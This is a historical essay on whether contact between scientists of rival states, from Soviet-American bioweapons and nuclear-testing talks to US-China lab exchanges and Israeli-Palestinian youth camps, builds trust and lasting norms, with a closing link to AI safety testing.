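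Soviet biologists seem to have accepted those rules. In 1986 Evgeniy Sverdlov of the Shemyakin Institute told American visitors that his group had designed its new laboratory to the second-highest containment level and was approaching the highest. The levels came from the American guidelines that followed Asilomar. So a norm of laboratory safety probably spread from West to East while the Soviet Union was breaking the norm against biological weapons.

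Asilomar could not have inspired the weapons programme, which the leadership had approved three years earlier. The techniques the delegates learned and the people they met may have helped the programme, but it is hard to say how much, because molecular biologists also published their methods.

### Sakharov's exile and the founding of CISAC

In January 1980, soon after Andrei Sakharov criticised the invasion of Afghanistan, the Soviet government exiled him to the closed city of Gorky. Sakharov had helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became the country's best-known dissident. The US National Academy of Sciences responded in February by suspending its joint seminars with the Soviet Academy for six months. It later extended the suspension, though individual scientists could still visit.

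That same year the American academy founded its Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC), which began regular talks with a Soviet counterpart in 1981. The academy was refusing to hold ordinary scientific seminars with the Soviet Academy while starting to talk to it about nuclear weapons. Arms control was presumably too urgent to put off, and small private talks did not honour the Soviet Academy as a public symposium would have. The exile still strained relations, and as late as 1986 American delegates warned their hosts that many American scientists would oppose joint research until Moscow resolved certain human rights cases.

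CISAC kept its meetings confidential. Its members could brief their own government, but they never issued joint conclusions with the Soviet side or told the public what anyone had said. When Soviet biologists proposed a joint document for both governments in 1989, the Americans refused because of this rule. The secrecy made it easier to speak frankly, but it also prevented other biologists from reading the discussions and challenging them.

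### Talks about weapons that one side was making

CISAC's group on biological weapons met Soviet scientists at the Shemyakin Institute in Moscow in October 1986. The group's chairman was Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist who had voted against the final statement at Asilomar. The institute's director, Ovchinnikov, was abroad and sent his regrets. Mirzabekov was one of the Soviet delegates.

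Minutes from the National Academy of Sciences (1986) describe a friendly meeting. Both sides quickly agreed that biological weapons had no rational military use for a superpower. A Soviet political scientist said he did not think anyone was violating the convention. John Steinbruner, an American political scientist, said the good news was that the problem lay almost entirely in the future, apart from one past incident that needed clearing up.

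In 1979 anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected, correctly, that it had come from a weapons plant. Zilinskas describes how spores escaped from a military production facility and drifted over part of the city. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. At the Moscow meeting, a doctor who had treated the victims lectured on the outbreak for two hours, with slides of the autopsies, and then he and an assistant answered the Americans' questions for two more. The American summary called the doctors "forthcoming".

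Some of the Soviet delegates may have known as little as their guests. They told the Americans privately that they had learned about Sverdlovsk only while preparing for the meeting. Lederberg (1986) noted that the Soviet scientists there, except for one foreign ministry official, had very little background in the subject. A government that wants foreigners to believe a false story has good reason to send people who believe it themselves, since even a very perceptive guest will find them sincere.

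Sverdlov, who led the Soviet side, argued for more exchanges because he thought contact builds trust. He said that if he were in frequent touch with Alexander Rich, a biologist from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he would be able to discount any allegation that Rich was developing biological weapons. But the allegations about the Soviet programme were true, and an American who followed the same reasoning would have dismissed them. Research on the contact hypothesis usually counts greater trust as a success, but between rivals it is a success only if the other side deserves that trust.

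In November 1986, the month after the meeting, the Politburo discussed the programme, which its papers called "Special Problems". Leitenberg reports that the leaders considered destroying the stockpiles and keeping the rest of the programme, though the destruction apparently did not begin until late 1989. The biologists' talks are unlikely to have prompted this. The Soviet government was negotiating a chemical weapons treaty that would bring in foreign inspectors, and it had to consider what they might find.

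By October 1989 the biologists were discussing inspections in some detail. According to the National Academy of Sciences (1989), a Soviet delegate proposed that each country set up a parliamentary committee whose members would hold permanent visas and inspect the other country's laboratories. The two sides also worked on an American plan to sort pathogens into classes and limit how much of each a laboratory could hold. A Soviet colonel objected that the proposed anthrax limit was too high because, by his estimate, it would allow 500 tons.

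The Americans then visited a military medical institute in Leningrad, where the director told them that his staff did no classified work. About three weeks later, Pasechnik, whose institute was in the same city, defected to Britain while on a trip to Paris. His debriefings gave Western governments their first detailed inside account of the programme.

Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times to close the programme. Gorbachev denied that it existed, but Leitenberg has no doubt, based on Politburo documents, that he knew about it. Western inspectors got into some of the facilities in 1991. The following year Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, admitted under American pressure that the Soviet Union had broken the convention.

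Personal contact did help one outsider investigate. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had discussed the Sverdlovsk outbreak with health officials in Moscow in 1986, and for some years he found the tainted-meat explanation plausible. In Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, he recalls that a relative who was a leader of Pugwash introduced him in Geneva to an official of the commission that oversaw Soviet military projects. In 1992, after Pasechnik had defected and the Soviet Union had dissolved, Meselson took a team to Sverdlovsk and found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military compound. His contacts helped him get there, but he needed the map of the victims to learn what had happened.

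### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, five months after taking power, and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused. It wanted to continue testing and argued that stations outside the Soviet Union could miss small explosions. It also said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the 150-kiloton limit the two countries had agreed in 1974.

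In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy that American scientists would set up three seismic stations around the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and that there would be three more around the American site in Nevada. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist, a vice-president of the Academy and an adviser to Gorbachev, arranged it on the Soviet side. He had also led the Soviet committee that met CISAC. The first station in Kazakhstan began work in July, about six weeks after the agreement. The Soviet government, which had rejected a large network of stations suggested by scientists at Pugwash in 1962, was now letting a private American group install instruments within about 200 kilometres of its test site.

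Soviet testing had halted, so the stations recorded earthquakes, quarry blasts and background noise instead of Soviet nuclear explosions. The ground was very quiet and its rock carried high-frequency waves well, so stations inside the country could detect much smaller explosions than distant stations could. In September 1987 the Soviet side set off chemical explosions of about 10 and 20 tons (0.01 and 0.02 kilotons), and the scientists used them to measure how signals from small blasts travelled.

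The measurements also bore on the American accusation of cheating. Rock deep under Nevada absorbs more of an explosion's energy than rock under eastern Kazakhstan, so a Soviet test produces a stronger distant signal than an American test of the same size. An analyst who judged Soviet tests by the Nevada scale would overestimate their size. Several American seismologists had already argued this, and the new data supported them.

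The project's stations showed what a monitoring network could do, but they never verified a test ban. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, after the United States had continued to test throughout the Soviet halt, and it had the Americans switch off their instruments during its tests. In 1988 the two governments ran their own joint experiment, in which each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's site, and in 1990 they ratified the 1974 limit with new inspection rules. The private project had made foreign instruments near a test site seem less outlandish. But the American government had been asking for on-site measurements before the NRDC became involved, and it preferred a different method, a cable buried close to the bomb.

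### A warhead on the Black Sea

Velikhov and the NRDC worked together again in July 1989, when American physicists boarded the Soviet cruiser *Slava* near Yalta. The ship carried a cruise missile with a nuclear warhead, and the physicists wanted to test whether they could detect the warhead from outside the launch tube. The Soviet government hoped to limit sea-launched cruise missiles, an area where the US Navy was ahead. The US government objected that inspectors could not tell a nuclear missile from a conventional one.

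The Americans placed a detector on the launch tube and recorded gamma rays characteristic of plutonium and uranium-235. A Soviet team in a helicopter detected neutrons from the warhead at a distance of tens of metres. The experiment showed that an inspector with access to a launcher could detect a warhead of this type. It provided much less evidence about warheads that a navy had shielded or hidden, because everyone on board knew where this one was. It also had little effect on the negotiations. The two countries signed a treaty on strategic weapons in 1991 but covered these missiles in separate declarations, without inspections.

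### Evangelista's explanation

In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista asks why Soviet leaders sometimes adopted ideas that Western scientists had urged on their own governments for years without success. His answer starts with the structure of the two states. In the Soviet Union, a few people at the top decided military policy. A scientist who could not reach them had no independent parliament or press to turn to, so most ideas from outside were never adopted. But if a leader accepted an idea, the party and the ministries were supposed to carry it out, and opponents had few ways to stop him.

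American scientists had the opposite problem. They could easily find a senator, a journalist or an official who would listen, but so could their opponents. In August 1986, for example, the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year, provided that the Soviet Union observed the same limit and accepted monitoring stations on its territory. House leaders dropped the measure in October, just before Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik.

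Evangelista adds that Gorbachev's reforms let more Soviet scientists get a hearing in the late 1980s. The reforms also let generals and ministries resist more openly, so a decision by the top leaders no longer settled the matter.

The seismic project fits this account. Velikhov knew Gorbachev, and American instruments were running in Kazakhstan within weeks of an agreement that no earlier Soviet leader would have allowed. Evangelista thinks that scientists and campaigners also influenced the Soviet halt in testing. Neither tough bargaining nor American pressure easily explains why Gorbachev extended the halt several times while the United States carried out about two dozen tests.

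But Gorbachev had other reasons for wanting a test ban. He wanted to spend less on the military and to win over Western public opinion. A ban would also have obstructed the American missile defence programme, which was developing a laser powered by a nuclear explosion. And he announced the halt ten months before the NRDC signed anything. Western campaigners had been calling for one, so contact of some kind may have come first, but these scientists did not give him the goal. They gave him a practical answer to Washington's complaint about verification when he needed one. By September 1986 he was talking in an interview about a supranational network to verify a ban. Without Velikhov and his American friends, he would probably still have stopped testing, but he is unlikely to have thought of inviting an environmental group to Semipalatinsk.

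Evangelista built his argument on nuclear testing, missile defence and conventional forces, so biological weapons offer a separate test of it. Ovchinnikov's career matches the theory closely. He was a scientist with foreign contacts and rare access to the top, he persuaded the leadership, and a huge programme followed within a few years. In 1986 Lederberg told his hosts at Ovchinnikov's institute that he believed any informed medical scientist would advise his government against biological weapons, though Ovchinnikov had advised his to build them. Evangelista's theory explains when Soviet scientists could influence policy, but not whether they would use that influence for restraint.

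The promised quick results also failed to appear when Gorbachev and Yeltsin dealt with the programme. Leitenberg writes that military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo, and that Yeltsin apparently thought he could abolish the programme by decree. Yeltsin left the officials who had run it in their jobs. This partly fits Evangelista's account of resistance during the reforms. But it also suggests that officials in a centralised state obey their leader quickly only where he can find out what they are doing. The generals controlled most of the information about biological weapons.

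### Why the test site opened and the germ laboratories did not

The obvious difference is that a test ban was easier to verify. An underground explosion shakes the ground hundreds of kilometres away, whereas research on a biological weapon can take place in an ordinary building with the same equipment used to make vaccines. Lederberg told the 1986 meeting that defining forbidden research might be an even more serious problem than detecting it. But these physical differences don't explain everything, because the governments had chosen to leave inspection out of the convention, and inspectors did get into Soviet facilities once a defector had told them where to look.

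The most important difference between the two fields seems to be that opening a Biopreparat laboratory would have revealed that the Soviet Union had been violating a treaty since 1975. Nuclear weapons were legal and everyone knew the country had them, so it could show one to an American without admitting anything. Secrecy alone doesn't explain the difference, since the design of a nuclear warhead was surely among the Soviet military's most closely guarded secrets, and Gorbachev's government still let foreigners point a detector at one. The treaty violation also explains why more meetings between biologists would probably not have helped. The Soviet scientists who knew the truth could not tell it without exposing their government and risking severe punishment.

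Gorbachev also had more reason to be open about nuclear testing than about biological weapons. He wanted the Americans to believe that a test ban could be verified, so every instrument they installed helped him. In biology he had a violation to hide. When the Americans and British confronted him about it in 1990 and 1991, he was also losing his hold on the country and relying more and more on the military and the KGB.

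The kind of contact also differed. The biologists talked, toured buildings and listened to lectures, and the Americans then had to decide whether to believe their hosts. The seismologists worked together on measurements that a colleague in California could check without trusting anyone in Kazakhstan. Their work came close to Allport's recommended conditions of equal standing, a practical goal, shared work and official approval. The biologists also had official approval, but the Soviet government was using their meetings to defend a false story.

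Two cases can't establish that joint measurement works and conversation doesn't, because the seismologists also had a legal subject, a detectable signal and a willing leader. They could take measurements only as long as Moscow wanted them to, and in February 1987 they had to switch off their instruments.

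## 1991 to 2022: Joint work between weapons laboratories

During the joint test-site experiment of 1988, American and Soviet weapons scientists worked side by side for months. Before that, they had met only at a few conferences, where the Soviet scientists hid which laboratories they came from. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet team, later said the main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists. In 1990 he invited some of them to Sarov, a city the government had taken off maps to hide its weapons laboratory.

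Siegfried Hecker, who directed the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, wanted to begin joint research but found little interest in Washington. Officials changed their minds in late 1991, Hecker (2017) recalls, because the Soviet Union was breaking up and President George H. W. Bush feared that its weapons scientists would spread their knowledge abroad. In February 1992 the directors of the two Russian weapons laboratories visited Los Alamos and its sister laboratory, Livermore. Two weeks later Hecker and five colleagues flew to Sarov. Earlier contact had led to the invitation, but the Americans could accept it only once their government had its own reason to let them go.

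The scientists drew up a list of problems to work on together, including the safety of nuclear weapons, protection against theft and the clean-up of polluted sites. Hecker heard that National Security Council staff said the document did not exist and threw it away. The energy secretary approved joint work only in basic science, so the laboratories began with physics experiments and conferences on computer modelling. Hecker says they eventually cooperated on almost everything on the list. Lindemuth, who reviewed these collaborations, also thinks the basic science prepared the way for work on nuclear material.

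### Guarding plutonium and uranium

By a 2013 estimate, Russia held at least 737 tonnes of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and 8 kilograms of plutonium can be enough for a bomb. Engineers divide the job of guarding such material into protection, control and accounting. Protection means using fences and alarms to keep outsiders away, control means limiting which employees can reach the material, and accounting means measuring and recording it so that somebody notices if a few kilograms disappear.

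Talmadge's *Striking a Balance* reports that the American laboratory directors paid for the earliest joint work from their discretionary funds. By late 1995 the laboratories' programme had spent $14 million, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The programme had improved controls at two research reactors and begun to supply Russian defence sites with monitors that detect attempts to carry nuclear material out. The American budget for securing this material then grew from about $41 million in 1995 to about $99 million in 1996.

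Teams from the American laboratories worked out upgrades with the staff of each site, paid for them under contracts, trained the Russians who would run the systems and returned to see them in use. By 2014 they had worked at dozens of sites and spent more than $1 billion, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020). Americans who returned to a site could see whether the alarms they had helped install were switched on, and the Russians could see whether the Americans delivered what they had promised. The relationship was unequal because the Americans paid, but Hecker told Los Alamos National Laboratory that the Russians were just as good at nuclear science as the Americans.

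The work grew quickly and then stalled in the late 1990s. Talmadge blames officials in both countries who took over decisions that the scientists doing the work had been making. A joint committee of the American and Russian academies heard similar complaints, and according to National Academies, American scientists felt they had become little more than project managers. Talmadge relied heavily on interviews, though, and laboratory staff have an obvious reason to blame officials.

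Another, simpler explanation is that the remaining sites were the most secret ones. In 2001 GAO reported that the Americans were improving security for 192 tonnes of material, while Russian worries about secrecy kept them from several hundred tonnes more. In 2007, after fifteen years of visits and friendships, the Americans still could not enter two sites with "vast amounts" of material, according to GAO.

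### What remained in Russia after 2014

Cooperation was weakening before Russia seized Crimea. In 2010 GAO questioned whether Russia's leaders were still committed to it. Moscow then announced that it would leave the International Science and Technology Center, which had paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research since the early 1990s. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates* connects this decision to the loss of political influence among Russian scientists, whom the laboratories had depended on to argue for cooperation within Russia.

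Bunn's *Steps for Rebuilding U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation* points out that the United States made the first cut in 2014, when the Obama administration stopped joint nuclear science and energy research over Ukraine. That December, Russia ended nearly all the joint work on securing nuclear material, and Congress has since barred most new spending on it. A few contracts ran until they expired, and some sites kept up limited contact without American money, but little joint work remained when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

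The fences and cameras presumably stayed in place. The officials and experts whom GAO interviewed for its 2020 report said Russia had improved some regulations and seemed to be funding security, though probably not enough to replace the American money. Outside experts thought the sites could probably still keep out intruders but were unlikely to guard adequately against theft by employees. Nobody interviewed could be sure, because Americans could no longer visit the sites, and the Russian government refused to let GAO speak to its officials.

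This uncertainty concerns the practices that would show whether a norm had lasted. A fence keeps people out whatever the guards think of it, but protection against insiders depends on staff checking trusted colleagues and keeping honest records even when no foreign visit is expected. The break in 2014 ended the visits that might have shown whether staff still did this.

Hecker believes that the spirit of collaboration was essential to containing the dangers of the Soviet collapse. He may be right that the Russians would not have let strangers near their plutonium. But most of what outsiders know about the partnership comes from participants, and the Belfer Center calls the two-volume history that Hecker edited one of only a handful of sources. The effect of the friendships is also hard to separate from the effect of the money, because Russia received both.

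### The survey of Russian scientists

Deborah Yarsike Ball of Livermore and the sociologist Theodore Gerber tried to measure the danger that had worried Bush. In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), they reported that a fifth of the scientists they surveyed would consider working in a "rogue" state. According to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's account of a lecture by Ball, the pair surveyed over 600 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 institutes about their willingness to move to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work. Half of the scientists had received a Western grant, 12 percent had applied without success and 38 percent had never applied.

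Of those with Western grants, 12 percent were willing to go, compared with 25 percent of everyone else. The figure for the whole sample was 21 percent, higher than these two would average, so Ball may have adjusted them for other differences between the groups. Ball concluded that "the programs work".

The grants may well have worked, but the survey can't show whether contact contributed. A grant brought money as well as foreign colleagues, at a time when state funding for Russian science had fallen by three quarters. A physicist who could pay his rent in Novosibirsk had less reason to move to Tehran, whatever he thought of Americans. The scientists who applied and won were also probably more accomplished, better connected abroad and fonder of the West to begin with, so many of them might have stayed away from Tehran without a grant.

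Scientists with Western grants were also less willing to go than those who had only Russian grants, which is hard to explain if all research money has the same effect. But the Western grants may have been larger, and self-selection could still explain the difference. Comparing the winners with the unsuccessful applicants would be better, since both groups had wanted Western partners. Ball's lecture combined the unsuccessful applicants with people who had never applied, and the unsuccessful applicants probably numbered fewer than a hundred, too few for a precise answer. Awarding grants by lottery among equally good applications would have removed the selection problem, but it would not have separated the effect of the money from that of the contact.

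The survey has other weaknesses. The US State Department funded it to evaluate its own grants, so recipients had a reason to give the answer the department would like. The Russian atomic ministry kept the researchers out of its institutes, so the sample missed the people who designed the bombs. Valentin Tikhonov did survey five of the closed nuclear cities, and *Study Commissioned by the Non-Proliferation Project* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2001) reported a "high potential" that many weapons experts there might sell their services.

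Ball and Gerber also measured willingness to move, which is different from a norm, because someone who stays at home for a grant may leave when it ends. Ball found that most of the scientists favoured controls on weapons researchers who want to work abroad and felt a strong moral responsibility for how others used their research. These views look much more like a norm, but Ball reported them for the sample as a whole, so they are no evidence that Western grants or Western colleagues produced them.

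### The exchange with China

The American laboratories hoped for a similar partnership with China. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, traces it to Yang Fujia, a physicist from Shanghai who had worked in Copenhagen in the 1960s alongside an American who later joined Los Alamos. The two stayed in touch, and from 1978 Yang used the connection to bring Chinese weapons scientists to New Mexico and to get Americans into Lop Nur, the Chinese nuclear test site. A professor could hardly have arranged this without official approval, and Deng Xiaoping's government wanted to learn from foreign science. Still, a friendship between two young researchers clearly gave their institutions a way to reach each other 15 years later.

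In October 1994 Hecker visited the China Academy of Engineering Physics in Mianyang, which designs China's warheads. He found his hosts candid and much like his own colleagues. They told him they wanted to make their weapons safer by carrying out a few more nuclear tests before a test ban treaty. That same week their institute tested a nuclear device at Lop Nur, which Hecker learned only later. According to Hui Zhang's historical research, which Hecker cites, the test helped to prove the principles of a more advanced warhead, which later made it possible to put several on one missile. China's first claimed demonstration of a safer explosive came in a test almost two years later. The hosts had broken no treaty and had said more tests were coming, but after a week of frank conversation Hecker had a poor idea of what the tests were for.

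The Chinese scientists wanted to collaborate in basic science, as the Russians had. The US government limited the exchange mainly to arms control and nuclear security, and had a committee from six government bodies oversee it. Prindle (1998), who managed China programmes at Sandia, the third American weapons laboratory, explains in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* that, unlike in the Russian arrangement, each side contributed its own share and the Americans sent no money.

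Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects a year later. The largest project, near Beijing in the summer of 1998, demonstrated how to guard a storeroom of nuclear material. The Chinese supplied the room, the material and the measuring instruments, and the Americans brought sensors, an alarm display and accounting software. At an earlier workshop on export controls, Americans explained how their laboratories help the government decide which nuclear technologies to restrict. Eighteen scientists travelled 28 hours from Mianyang to attend. A representative of their academy said the academy should have a similar role in China because "the government has to listen to us". This was an early sign of the expert influence that Haas describes. But the workshop can't have prompted China's new nuclear export rules, because the government issued them that same week.

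The Chinese turned down one proposal that closely resembled the seismic work in Kazakhstan. The Americans had suggested recording mining explosions in both countries, to help tell them apart from nuclear tests. The institute that had run China's tests feared that the recordings would let outsiders calculate the size of past nuclear tests. Unlike Gorbachev, Chinese officials seem to have had no reason of their own to accept that kind of exposure.

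### The Cox Report

In 1998 the US House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. That October the committee also began investigating the weapons laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, a modern American warhead carried on submarines.

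The committee's summary, *PRC Theft of U.S. Nuclear Warhead Design*, accuses China of stealing classified information on all the most advanced American warheads. It lists "extensive interactions with scientists" from the weapons laboratories among the methods, along with espionage and reading published papers. In March 1999 The New York Times reported a breach at Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a Chinese American scientist there. Prosecutors had him held in solitary confinement but never charged him with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him.

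The exchange ended that year. American officials and members of Congress discouraged contact, and the Chinese government broke off relations with the laboratories. China can't have learned about the W-88 through the joint projects, because the informant came forward in 1995 and the projects began in 1997. But Chinese scientists had been visiting the laboratories since the 1970s, so the timing doesn't rule out other scientific contact as the source.

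Several of the people involved wanted to resume joint work. In January 2004 Hecker met Hu Side, his former host in Mianyang, who supported the idea. But the general in charge of China's warhead programme wanted a letter from Washington stating that the past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Linton Brooks, who ran the American programme, could get his colleagues to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial", because they believed the Cox Report. Hu explained that the general would not give way because the accusations had humiliated China's weapons pioneers, whose friends and relatives seemed to think they had stolen their best ideas. Washington never sent the letter. Hecker and Hu were still on good terms after five years without an exchange, but this did not enable their laboratories to work together again.

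### Whether contact gave away secrets

The Cox committee's charge was partly right. In 1999, a panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah reported to the director of central intelligence that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage and that this had probably sped up its weapons work. The panel thought Chinese designers had more likely used the information to guide their own designs than to copy American ones. It found no sign that the thefts had yet changed China's deployed weapons. It recommended a separate study of the laboratory contacts, which might have value for safety and nonproliferation. Scholars at Stanford criticised the Cox Report more harshly, finding some of its facts wrong and some of its conclusions unwarranted.

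Hecker uses these findings to defend scientific contact, and says that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos. He directed the laboratory from 1986 to 1997, so he is not a neutral witness. His account also gives critics of contact a stronger argument than the alleged theft of blueprints. He thinks the Chinese visitors cared less about particular secrets than about how Americans organise research: how they train people, test computer codes against experiments and combine basic science with weapons work. After 1999 the Mianyang academy rebuilt itself along roughly these lines and became, in Hecker's judgement, competitive in most of the relevant technologies. Security officers could not have prevented this by checking documents, because none of this knowledge was classified. But the academy may have got much of it from Chinese students at American universities,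 and it is hard to say how much the laboratory visits added.

The objection arose in Russia in a different form. The US Energy Department ran a programme to find civilian work for former Soviet weapons scientists. Officials at ten Russian and Ukrainian weapons institutes told auditors that the programme helped them attract and keep younger scientists, according to FEDweek. Some of the institutes involved also supplied expertise for the nuclear power plant Russia was building in Iran. Arnaudo's *GAO Report Chides Energy Department Program* says this led some lawmakers to ask whether American money was indirectly helping Iran's nuclear programme.

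Defenders of contact can reply that Americans learned a great deal too. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, brought home rock samples from Lop Nur, which could help American scientists interpret the seismic signals of Chinese tests. Three of the five Americans who toured Chinese weapons sites in 1990 worked in intelligence analysis. When Chinese scientists asked to see the Nevada test site in return, Washington refused. After the break in 1999, the United States lost one of its few ways to learn about China's weapons programme, which was about to grow quickly.

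It also makes sense to judge the risk topic by topic, since knowing how to keep an inventory of plutonium does not help anyone design a smaller warhead. Even so, officials sometimes refused to share safety technology. Chinese scientists asked Agnew for help with permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent anyone from setting off a weapon without authority. The Energy Department said the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted, presumably because Americans had as much reason as anyone to want locks on Chinese weapons.

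### The talks that continued

The Chinese government cut off contact with the American laboratories in 1999 but kept talking to the US National Academy of Sciences. CISAC, the Academy committee that had begun with Soviet scientists in 1981, held regular meetings with the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control, and Hu Side took part. In 2008 the two sides published an English-Chinese glossary of nuclear security terms. The glossary is a modest achievement, because two people can agree on how to translate "no first use" while disagreeing about whether to believe the promise. But people can still use it when visas are refused or relations are bad, including negotiators who have never met its compilers.

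The talks probably survived because they were further from government. Yang Fujia had once advised Hecker to come to China either as a scientist or as an official, with "no mixing", but staff of the American weapons laboratories were always a bit of both. Hecker could not restart the exchange while he was at Los Alamos. Soon after moving to Stanford University in 2005, he was holding workshops with Hu and other scientists from the same Chinese weapons institutes, on many of the same subjects. The workshops continued for more than a decade, although after 2013 China severely restricted its scientists' foreign travel and most meetings had to take place in Beijing.

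Policies that these conversations changed are harder to find. Hecker says that his Chinese colleagues at first dismissed nuclear terrorism as a foreign problem, and that several visits and workshops persuaded them to take it seriously before the 2008 Beijing Olympics. Chinese agencies then worked with American ones to improve protection at 11 facilities and remove thousands of radioactive sources. But Hecker also reports that Hu raised the security of the Olympics when they met in January 2004, and any host government would have worried about it after the attacks of September 2001. In 2020, Brad Roberts reviewed several US–China nuclear dialogues and found that they had helped each side understand the other's terms and doctrines but had not led to lasting changes in policy or reduced mistrust much.

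The most tangible results came from civilian institutes, which resumed cooperation with the American laboratories in the 2000s. A nuclear security training centre that grew out of an agreement with the Obama administration opened in Beijing in 2016. Hecker writes in one passage that he isn't sure how much of this the managers of China's warhead complex adopted, but in another that he believes cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites. The first view seems safer, because Americans lost their direct connection to the complex in 1999.

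The Mianyang academy also began a partnership with the Russian weapons laboratories in the early 1990s. It outlasted both American programmes and was still going in 2020, when the academy's president sent the laboratories medical supplies during the pandemic, with a letter about their deep friendship. The partnership mostly covers the science behind nuclear weapons, and Russian publications about it contain little on securing nuclear material or preventing terrorism.

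## 1990 to 2020: Workshops, youth camps and study abroad across hostile lines

Nobody surveyed the weapons scientists before and after they met, so it is hard to say how much contact changed them. Researchers have run such surveys with people from opposite sides of ethnic and national conflicts, and have sometimes compared the participants with others who stayed at home. Most participants were teenagers or students. The best-known exceptions are the influential Israelis and Palestinians who attended private workshops run by Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist at Harvard.

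*Long-Term Effects of Peace Workshops in Protracted Conflicts* (Malhotra and Liyanage, 2005) evaluated a four-day workshop in Sri Lanka, which was then divided by a long ethnic war. A year later, participants showed more empathy toward the other ethnic group than two groups who had not attended, and gave more money to help its poor children. The donations are useful evidence because people can easily claim empathy on a questionnaire, but donating costs them money.

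This result is encouraging for people who organise short dialogues, since a Pugwash conference also lasts about four days. It conflicts with *Lessons from Research on Peace Education in Israel/Palestine*, a review that lists among its lessons that short educational programmes cannot have lasting effects. However, the comparison groups may have differed from the participants in ways that also affect generosity, and giving to a poor child is very different from holding one's own side to a standard.

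### Three weeks in Maine

The charity Seeds of Peace brings Israeli and Palestinian teenagers to a summer camp in Maine for three weeks. The organisers designed it around Allport's four conditions. Campers from both sides share cabins and dining tables, speak only English and take on challenges that require cooperation. They also spend 90 minutes a day discussing the conflict with trained facilitators.

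Schroeder and Risen (2016), in *Befriending the enemy*, surveyed 279 campers, about 15 years old on average, over three summers from 2010 to 2012. On the first and last days, the campers rated how positive, close and similar they felt to people from the other side, and how much they trusted them. In later years the survey also asked questions such as whether people on the other side were rational. Average scores rose by roughly half a standard deviation (0.5σ) during each summer's camp. The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread, and researchers use it to compare results from different scales. A change of 0.1σ is small and 0.4σ is moderate, so the camp's immediate effect was fairly large.

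The campers liked the people they had met from the other side much more than the other side as a whole, rating the first about 5.5 and the second about 3.9 on a seven-point scale. Campers who felt warmer toward the individuals also tended to feel warmer toward the group, so generalisation did occur, but it was far from complete. An American scientist who comes to trust a Chinese colleague may likewise remain wary of Chinese laboratories.

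In 2011 and 2012 Schroeder and Risen sent the campers another survey at least nine months after they went home. The 86 who replied had averaged 4.2 on arrival and about 4.8 at the end of camp, and they now averaged 4.4. Roughly two fifths of the improvement had lasted, leaving them about 0.2 standard deviations above where they started.

Even this may be too optimistic. Only 28 of the 86 were Palestinians, and those who replied had been more positive before camp than those who did not. There was no comparison group, so events in the region or growing a year older could explain some of the change. The campers were also strongly self-selected. Only 2 percent of the Israeli campers surveyed in 2012 thought that lasting peace would never come, compared with 49 percent of Israelis in a national poll the year before. About a third of that year's campers already had a good personal relationship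 with someone on the other side.

The camp's founder, John Wallach, used to advise campers to "make one friend". To test this, Schroeder and Risen asked each camper to name the five people at camp they felt closest to. Around six in ten named someone from the other side. These campers felt warmer toward the other side's campers when they went home, and having one such friend seemed to help about as much as having several.

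The evidence that one friendship has a lasting effect is weaker. In 2011, campers who had made a friend from the other side still had better attitudes nine months later. In 2012 they did not, but campers who had kept or gained such a friend since leaving did. Schroeder and Risen draw on both results to advise making and keeping one friend. But they tried three versions of the friendship measure each year, on about 40 people, and a different version predicted later attitudes each time, which could easily happen by chance. In two of the three summers, campers who arrived with better opinions of the other side were more likely to make a friend from that side.

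### Whether contact changes conduct toward one's own side

If people object when someone on their own side breaks a norm, that is better evidence of the norm than friendly feelings are. In *Estimating the effect of intergroup contact over years*, Asimovic, Ditlmann and Samii (2024) tried to measure something close to this in a sports league for Jewish and Arab-Palestinian youth in Israel. They asked participants whether they would condemn a peer's aggression toward the other group, and whether they would explain that group's point of view to friends.

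Two of the three researchers had earlier studied 149 young people in Israel, comparing how attitudes changed over time among those who joined a programme of this kind and those who did not. Participants became somewhat more willing to censure their own group's provocations, but the result was only marginally significant, so chance could fairly easily have produced it. Jewish participants came to think better of Arab-Palestinians, while Arab-Palestinian participants came to think worse of Jews.

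Among the Jewish participants, better attitudes seemed to explain the greater willingness to object, but the researchers found no such connection among the Arab-Palestinian participants. If that pattern is real, people can hold their own side to a standard without liking the other side any better. That would be encouraging for safety norms, because a Chinese engineer could insist on testing a dangerous model regardless of how they feel about Americans.

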